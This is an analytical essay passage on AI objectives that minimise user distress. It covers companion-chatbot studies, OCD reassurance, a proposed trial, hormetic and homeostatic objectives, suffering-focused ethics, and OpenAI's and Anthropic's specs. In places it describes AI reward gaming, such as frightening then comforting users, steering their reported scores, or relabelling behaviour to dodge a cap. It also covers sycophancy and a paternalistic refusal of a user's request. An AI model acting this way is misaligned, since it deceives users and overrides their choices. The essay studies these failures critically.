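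Warmer models made people more attached. Their users were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and more interested in having an AI companion in future. Some people became sadder about parting from the AI while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible early sign of dependence. For every 23 people given a warmer model instead of a colder one, about one more showed this pattern. People with addictions can also want something more while enjoying it less, but these participants were members of the general public whose ratings changed only mildly, and nobody had diagnosed them with an addiction.

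The trial suggests that a chatbot can cheer people up every day without making them more or less depressed or anxious after a month. It provides little evidence about longer use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion app, for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing and less contact with people. But only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the later survey. Participants had chosen to use the app themselves, and unhappy people may be more likely to keep using it.

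### Treatment and reassurance

Kirk and colleagues studied general-purpose AI that people used for emotional support, which they distinguish from AI trained to provide therapy. Their results therefore don't show whether therapy chatbots reduce symptoms. Therapists usually ask people to work on their problems, so a chatbot built to provide therapy need not rely on soothing its users.

Reassurance can be a problem for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder because it can keep a fear going. A husband will eventually tire of reassuring a wife who fears that germs on her hands will kill her baby, but a chatbot will keep answering her. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* argues that because chatbots are fast, patient and agreeable, they readily provide the momentary relief that strengthens obsessions. It recommends that clinicians routinely ask patients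 about their AI use and help them reduce it gradually, but nobody has yet tested the proposed treatment steps.

A distress score would be misleading here because reassurance can relieve patients and still backfire. In interviews for *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, all the patients with OCD said that reassurance usually made them feel better, and one described being "overwhelmed with relief". Only half of those with health anxiety felt any better afterwards. Patients also recognized that reassurance could backfire. The interviews were about reassurance in general, and no good trial shows that chatbots make OCD worse. The concern about chatbots rests on what therapists know about reassurance from people, which justifies caution but is a poor basis for estimating how many users are at risk.

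### The missing trial

Nobody appears to have randomly assigned people to either an AI that minimizes their distress or a different AI, then followed them for a year or more. The sycophantic chatbot agreed with people, which is only one way to make them feel better, and the warm companion was meant to form a relationship with them. A system trained to reduce measured distress might instead change the subject, or suggest that a nervous student skip her exam.

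A good trial would give one group an AI rewarded for lowering the distress users report by the end of a conversation. A second group would get an equally warm and capable AI trained to help people with their problems, even when that meant raising something unwelcome. If one AI were colder than the other, the trial might only show that people dislike a cold machine. A third group, with no AI, would show whether either system was better than nothing.

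The researchers would record distress after each conversation and again every few months. They would also need to know what people did, such as whether they sat their exams, saw a doctor about a worrying symptom or kept in touch with friends. School and medical records would help, since an AI that changes how people report their feelings could also change how they answer a survey.

Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups at the conventional 5% cutoff, researchers need roughly

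people per group = 15.7 / d²

A trial would need about 390 people per group to detect a difference of 0.2, which is about the size of the fall in social satisfaction after three weeks of agreement, and 1,570 per group to detect a difference of 0.1. If only 37% of participants stayed to the end, as in the Character.AI study, researchers would have to recruit more than 4,200 per group to detect the smaller difference. The results would still be doubtful if the people doing badly were the ones who left.

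An average could also hide opposite effects on different people. Relief might help someone grieving but hold back someone with a phobia, so the researchers should decide in advance which groups to examine separately. They would also need to monitor people at high risk and withdraw anyone who was clearly getting worse. It would be wrong to give a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder unlimited reassurance for a year only to observe the effect.

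The main worry about distress-minimizing AI would look much weaker if the group using it felt better for the whole year and did just as well in their studies, health and friendships, and much stronger if they felt better each evening but sat fewer exams and saw fewer friends.

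## What a welfare objective should do with distress

To judge which AI did better in such a trial, researchers would have to decide what counts as a good result. Developers face the same decision when they choose what to reward. They need a welfare objective, a precise statement of what an AI system should try to achieve for the people it serves. Such an objective could treat distress in several ways.

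### One dreaded conversation

Suppose a woman shares the care of her elderly mother with her brother, who has stopped doing his part. She plans to confront him tomorrow and dreads it. She tells an AI assistant that her distress is 7 out of 10 and asks for help. She could do at least three things, with these invented effects on her distress:

| What she does | Tonight | Worst moment after tonight | Average over the next year |
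|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the conversation off | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Rehearses the conversation and has it | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Pays for a carer and stops speaking to her brother | 4 | 5 | 2 |

An assistant that minimized her distress tonight, like a model trained on a simulated user's mood, would probably help her put off the conversation with her brother. If it minimized her distress over the whole year instead, it would advise her to stop speaking to him. Using the longer period accounts for the practice she loses by putting off the conversation, but her total distress still leaves out whatever is good about having a brother.

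If the assistant tried to keep her distress between 2 and 4, it would rate the conversation and the break about equally for most of the year. It might prefer the break, because its worst moment is closer to that range. An assistant that tried only to prevent severe distress, say 7 or above, would reject the conversation because of its worst moment and have no preference between the other two options.

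If missing her brother raised the average in the last row to 4, the year-long total would be lower with the conversation, so the advice would change. But a woman who missed her brother less would get the opposite advice, even if she cared just as much about staying close to him.

An assistant could also treat her distress as evidence about its causes and ask what she is afraid of, because different problems could give her the same score of 7. If she doesn't know what to ask her brother for, they can work that out together. If he has been violent, she shouldn't see him alone. If she dreads every disagreement, even with people who have always been kind to her, rehearsing the conversation might help.

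Watching what she does wouldn't be enough either. Sennesh and Ramstead point out that nobody can work out a person's values from her behaviour alone, because behaviour also depends on beliefs. If she keeps postponing the conversation, she may care more about peace than fairness, or she may wrongly expect her brother to explode. They want AI systems to model how feelings arise in the body and brain, but their model so far covers a roundworm. So for now an assistant would learn more by asking her, although they also cite evidence that people are poor at reporting their own preferences.

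To decide what to do about the cause of her distress, the assistant also needs to know her goals. If she wants her brother to share the work and wants to stay close to him, only the conversation could achieve both. Her informed goals are the ones she would keep if she knew the relevant facts, such as that her brother lost his job last month. Distress still counts, because she would presumably like to reach her goals in the least unpleasant way.

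Goals can also be misleading. A depressed person may want only to be left alone, and an assistant that talks to someone every day can gradually change what she wants. Distress is a useful check. If she becomes more miserable as the assistant follows her instructions more closely, the assistant should ask whether those instructions still express what she wants.

### A limit on repetition

The woman might ask for reassurance ten times before midnight. *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to calculate how often an AI should repeat a behaviour. The method, called hormetic alignment, treats each repetition as a dose on a hormetic curve.

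The method uses Solomon and Corbit's opponent-process theory, which holds that a pleasant event causes a brief pleasure (the a-process) followed by a weaker but longer dip in mood (the b-process). Someone who eats a sweet, for example, enjoys it and then feels slightly flat. If she eats one every few minutes, the dips overlap and can pull her mood below where it started.

Henry and colleagues simulate this with the kind of equations that pharmacologists use for drugs:

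*the AI acts → a fast signal produces pleasure → a slow signal builds up and produces the dip → both signals fade*

The fast signal fades at 2% a minute and the slow one at 0.4%. Each signal has little effect on mood in small amounts, but the effect grows rapidly in larger amounts until it reaches a maximum. The dip can become three times as strong as the pleasure, but only once the slow signal has built up.

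Behavioural frequency response analysis looks for the best steady rate. If the AI acts f times a minute for long enough, the person's average mood settles at a constant level. With the standard settings, the formula for that level simplifies to

mood = f² / (f² + 0.02²) − 3f² / (f² + (0.004E)²)

The first term is the pleasure and the second is the dip. E is the amount of slow signal at which the dip reaches half its maximum strength, so someone with a higher E can take more repetition. With E at 12.4, the formula gives these results, where 0 is the person's normal mood:

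| One action every | Pleasure | Dip | Mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 minutes | 0.06 | 0.03 | +0.03 |
| 67 minutes | 0.36 | 0.25 | +0.11 |
| 40 minutes | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| 20 minutes | 0.86 | 1.51 | −0.65 |

Henry and colleagues imagined an AI that makes paperclips for an office of ten people, who need roughly one an hour. They adjusted the parameter E until mood peaked at about that rate. The benefit disappears at one paperclip every 40 minutes. They call this rate the hormetic limit.

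The researchers use behavioural count response analysis to find the best number of actions in a single burst. They fix the AI's speed, vary how many times it acts, and add up the effect on mood over a set period. They have to simulate each case because mood never settles during a short burst. For an office that sometimes needs five paperclips at once, they adjusted E until five was the best number, which put the limit at about 12. The AI would then wait for mood to recover before making more.

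To extend this to other behaviours, people would enter values for a few familiar ones in a database. The AI would estimate values for a new behaviour from similar entries, or ask a person if there were none.

Hormetic alignment limits the AI's behaviour and does not propose giving people doses of distress. In its model, pleasure comes first and harm later, the reverse of the stress experiments, in which young monkeys had an unpleasant experience and later benefited. The model does not imply that a contented person would benefit from being upset.

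Reassurance might need such a limit. One reassuring reply may help the woman sleep, but by the tenth she may mostly be learning to ask again. However, the after-effect in the model is a dip in mood, whereas the problem with reassurance in obsessive-compulsive disorder is that a mistaken belief persists, so the model would have to be rebuilt to represent it.

This work had no human participants. Because Henry and colleagues chose E to produce the answer they wanted, their simulations show that the model can represent a limit but not where any real limit lies. The result is also very sensitive to E. They report using 9.2 for the steady rate and 12.4 for the burst, but they may have swapped the two, because their formula matches their results for the steady rate only with 12.4. With 9.2, the limit falls from one action every 40 minutes to one every 114. Two people whose E differed by a quarter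 would therefore have limits almost three times apart. Nobody has measured E for reassurance.

Henry and colleagues suggest estimating such values by asking people about their mood several times a day, perhaps alongside brain scans. They acknowledge that researchers have done little to measure how quickly emotional responses fade. Designers would also have to rule out the settings of the model that produce no limit.

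An AI could also get round a limit by slightly changing its behaviour. If the database capped "reassurance", the AI might switch to "encouragement" that had the same effect. The researchers accept that nearly identical behaviours may be hard for the system to tell apart. They also warn that an AI that knew about the limit might start to favour short-term results.

A simpler application may be more promising. The team earlier designed a social media filter that reduces the share of polarizing or harmful posts based on what a user has recently viewed. Users could set their own limits, so nobody would need to measure their true curve. The filter has worked in simulations but still needs to be tested with people.

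### Keeping distress within a range

Animals keep many things within a range. No animal takes in as much water as it possibly can, as Sennesh and Ramstead note in their criticism of treating living things as reward maximizers. They mention homeostatic reinforcement learning as one alternative. In the version that Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed, an agent earns reward for moving closer to a target:

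reward = distance from target before acting − distance after acting

An animal that is two units short of water gets a reward of 1 for drinking one unit. If it already has enough, the same drink gets a reward of -1. An objective that scores actions this way is attractive for AI safety because an agent that has reached its target has no reason to go further.

A target range works less well when the quantity is another person's distress. Suppose the target is a score from 2 to 4. An assistant that lowered the woman's distress from 7 to 4 would earn 3 points and have no reason to reduce her remaining worry, which might be what gets her to pick up the phone. But it would also earn a point by raising a calm person's distress from 1 to 2. Even if people with a little past adversity do slightly better on average, that doesn't justify upsetting someone who is calm.

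Penalizing only scores above 4 removes the incentive to upset people. The assistant would then leave mild worry alone, but it still couldn't distinguish a woman who scores 3 because her brother is helping from one who scores 3 because she has given up on him.

Under the formula above, an assistant that frightened someone, raising her distress from 4 to 8, and then comforted her back to 4 would lose four points and regain them. If the developers rewarded improvements and ignored setbacks, it would gain four points each time it did this. With any target range, an assistant could also satisfy the objective just as well by persuading people to report middling distress as by improving their lives.

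### Putting suffering first

Some philosophers would still put the relief of suffering ahead of everything else in the woman's life. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give priority to reducing suffering over creating happiness or other goods. Negative utilitarianism, the strictest of them, aims only to minimize suffering. Karl Popper, whose work inspired it, argued that a person in pain makes a direct moral appeal for help, and that there is no similar appeal to make someone happier who is already doing well.

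The argument is strongest for severe suffering. A patient in agony can't enjoy her friendships or achievements while it lasts, and few people who have felt such pain would accept more of it for a pleasant holiday. An objective can reflect this by giving severe distress extra weight. If one person has a distress score of 9 and ten others score 2 each, adding the scores gives the ten more weight than the one (20 compared with 9). Squaring each score before adding gives the one person more weight (81 compared with 40).

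A careful defender of these views would count suffering over time, including the mother's and the brother's, rather than minimize tonight's distress score. She might well recommend the conversation if it prevented months of exhaustion. She could also point out that strong pain relief for a patient already in hospital and treatment for depression usually do people good.

Pain serves as a warning, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to get rid of it. In an essay he describes as speculative, published on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik asks whether a mind could use milder signals instead. Such a mind would run on "gradients of bliss", so every feeling would be pleasant and bad news would just be less pleasant than good news.

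One mathematical point in favour is that, for a simple learning agent with a fixed lifespan, adding the same amount to every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. If one plan earns −3 over ten steps and another earns −8, adding 1 at each step changes the totals to 7 and 2, and the first plan is still better by 5. Such an agent learns from differences between rewards, so none of them has to be negative. The result no longer holds if the agent can affect how long it lives, because living longer would then earn extra reward.

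Experiments on feedback also offer some support. In early studies with two possible answers, rats and people learned faster when researchers penalized mistakes than when they rewarded successes. A study with four categories found no difference. The advantage probably came from the information rather than the unpleasantness, because "wrong" reveals the right answer when there are only two.

Tomasik also discusses a serious objection by Len Schubert. A robot that felt pleasure instead of pain when it took care of an injured leg would try to get injured so that it could enjoy the care. If it got pleasure from narrow escapes, it would look for danger. An engineer could instead shift all the robot's feelings upwards until the worst was mildly pleasant. But Schubert doubts that its pain would be gone if it still yelled for help when injured and behaved exactly as before.

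Tomasik largely accepts this and concludes that a working civilization probably couldn't eliminate pain completely. But he thinks it could reduce suffering dramatically, because different feelings can often serve the same purpose. For example, a teacher can prepare students for a maths test by being entertaining or by threatening to fail them. People who are usually in a good mood can generally hold down a job as well as people who are usually in a low mood.

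This part of the defence works well for the woman and her brother. If a good plan lowers her dread from 7 to 3 and she still talks to him, the milder worry was enough to prompt the conversation, and there is no reason to think the other four points were helping her. An assistant should look for such a plan before it accepts that her comfort and her interests conflict.

### What else might matter

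Someone who thinks that achievement, truth and relationships matter in themselves would still object to some ways of making the woman comfortable. The assistant might calm her by imitating her voice and phoning her brother, but then she would not have spoken to him herself about something important to them both. It might also calm her by falsely telling her that he feels guilty and is about to apologize, but then she would be wrong about him.

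Robert Nozick's experience machine is the standard argument for this view. The machine would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they want to do things and know the truth, as well as feel good. But when the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, many chose to stay, so part of the reluctance to plug in may be attachment to the life they know rather than a desire for the truth.

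A suffering-focused philosopher can reply that people learned to value truth and friendship because these usually prevent suffering. That may explain where the values came from, but it doesn't show that the values are mistaken. However, theories that value achievement don't imply that dread is valuable, because achievements usually require difficulty, and a person can do something difficult calmly.

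The two sides therefore disagree less in practice than in theory. Both can agree to relieve agony that nobody has chosen and to make worthwhile things less unpleasant, but they disagree about whether other goods can justify moderate distress. A reasonable compromise is to give very strong priority to relieving severe, unwanted suffering and to let people make their own trade-offs about milder distress.

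The word "unwanted" matters because a woman in labour may decline pain relief, and a mourner may want to be at a funeral that will be the worst hour of her year. A system that tried to reduce all severe distress would discourage both choices, and would also reject the conversation with the brother because the distress peaks at 8. A fixed threshold creates another problem. If a score of 7 brings help and a 6 brings none, people who need help will learn to say 7. Extra weight that rises gradually, as in the squared scores, gives them less reason to exaggerate.

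### Positive alignment

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that preventing harm is too narrow an aim for AI. They want AI systems that are safe and also help people and the natural world flourish. They compare today's safety research with twentieth-century psychology, which became good at diagnosing illness but couldn't use those diagnoses to say what a good life is.

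They picture an AI's possible behaviour as a landscape. Failures such as flattery and manipulation are hollows that the system can roll into, and safety rules are hills that push it away from them. A wide area of behaviour that is merely "not-unsafe" lies between the hills and anything worth reaching. Positive alignment would add hollows in good places, so that training draws the system towards supporting people's health, relationships and sense of purpose. An assistant that cheered the woman up and changed the subject would be in the middle area, because it would break no safety rule but would not help with her mother's care.

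Laukkonen and colleagues see a similar imbalance in negative utilitarianism. They concede that harm is easier to measure than flourishing, and that avoiding harm is easier to justify to people with different values. These are considerable advantages for a company serving people in many countries.

They also suggest that aiming at flourishing could prevent problems such as flattery, rather than leaving developers to fix them one at a time. Their main support is that positive psychology, which studies strengths and wellbeing, has reduced some psychiatric symptoms. This analogy is hopeful, but it isn't evidence about training AI.

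A flourishing score would also be a proxy. It would cover more of life than a distress score, so it would be harder for a system to raise the score by harming people in ways it didn't measure. But it would still rely mostly on what people report, and a persuasive chatbot could convince a lonely man that his life was full of meaning. Someone would also have to decide how to weigh friendship against health. Laukkonen and colleagues want users and communities to make those choices, with many centres of oversight instead of a single authority.

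### Comfort and paternalism

An AI that looks after people's long-term interests could easily become paternalistic, overriding their choices for their own good. If the woman asks the assistant to write a message cancelling the meeting with her brother, and it refuses because it has decided that she needs to face him, it is treating her as a child. It also knows very little about the situation, because it has heard only one side of a family dispute. The effects of the conversation may take months to appear and depend more on her brother's new job than on anything she says.

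Withholding comfort is even harder to justify. If an assistant tells the woman that many people would dread this conversation, she can still have it, and she might be more willing to. Much of the apparent conflict between comfort and growth comes from confusing kindness with helping someone avoid a difficulty. An assistant that was cold to her to teach her to cope would be relying on a benefit that few studies have found, even for much larger challenges.

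Declining to remove a difficulty that someone has chosen is different from imposing one. If the woman asks to practise and the assistant plays her brother at his most stubborn, she has chosen the discomfort and can stop at any time. The assistant can rely on her judgement instead of a theory of how much stress is good for her. If it tried to toughen her up by pretending, without warning, that her brother had sent an angry message, it would be imposing distress. Justifying that would require good evidence that this particular woman would benefit and could not benefit in a gentler way. The assistant would almost never have such evidence, and it would also be deceiving her.

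The harder cases involve someone who wants different things at different times. She might say on Monday, "Don't let me back out," and then ask for an excuse on Thursday. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which people authorize a system to hold them to their deeper aims, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else chooses those aims. Monday's request justifies a reminder on Thursday, and perhaps a question about what has changed, but not a flat refusal, because she may have learned something since Monday. A patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder might agree with her therapist that a chatbot should stop answering her questions about germs. Her consent makes that very different from a company imposing the same rule on everyone who seems anxious.

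The distinction is easy to abuse if people forget that the person must have chosen the difficulty. It doesn't excuse a government office that leaves its benefit forms confusing, because applicants didn't choose that confusion. People don't choose poverty, illness or a partner's violence either. An assistant that can make the paperwork easier should do so.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

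OpenAI's published guidelines come closest to following a person's informed goals. On 29 October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The revised spec's five main values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

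Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to comfort, which warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" or privately decides what someone really wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and can raise those points with her. It shouldn't treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made. In one example, a person might realize that a choice that "seems harder in the moment" fits her deeper commitments better.

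That is very close to the case of the woman and her brother. The assistant could mention that putting him off would leave her doing all the caring for longer, and then help with whatever she chose, including writing the message to cancel the meeting.

*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, under the Spec, the model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is unsure of. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, adds that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, although it can take a side when asked. It could therefore write the woman a one-sided pep talk if she asked for one, but it shouldn't volunteer that her brother is entirely to blame just because she seems to hope so.

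In the Spec, "care" means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work, so it has less to do with comfort than the word suggests. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI removed guidance about kindness and loving humanity, apparently for style. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. The woman's tenth request for reassurance in one evening would be a difficult case.

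*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's equivalent document by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, addresses long-term interests more explicitly. It asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and it discourages reliance that people wouldn't endorse on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while helping them find support elsewhere. The constitution also warns against lecturing people and being condescending about their ability to make their own decisions.

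Claude's standard of honesty is stricter than the one most people follow with their friends, because it rules out even white lies. Claude may still choose what to emphasize and phrase things compassionately. It could tell the woman that she has prepared well and that her request is fair, if both are true, but not that the conversation is bound to go well.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its Model Spec, and Anthropic says that Claude's outputs might not always live up to its constitution. A written rule also has limited effect if the reward signal conflicts with it. OpenAI's Model Spec already told models not to be sycophantic when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025.
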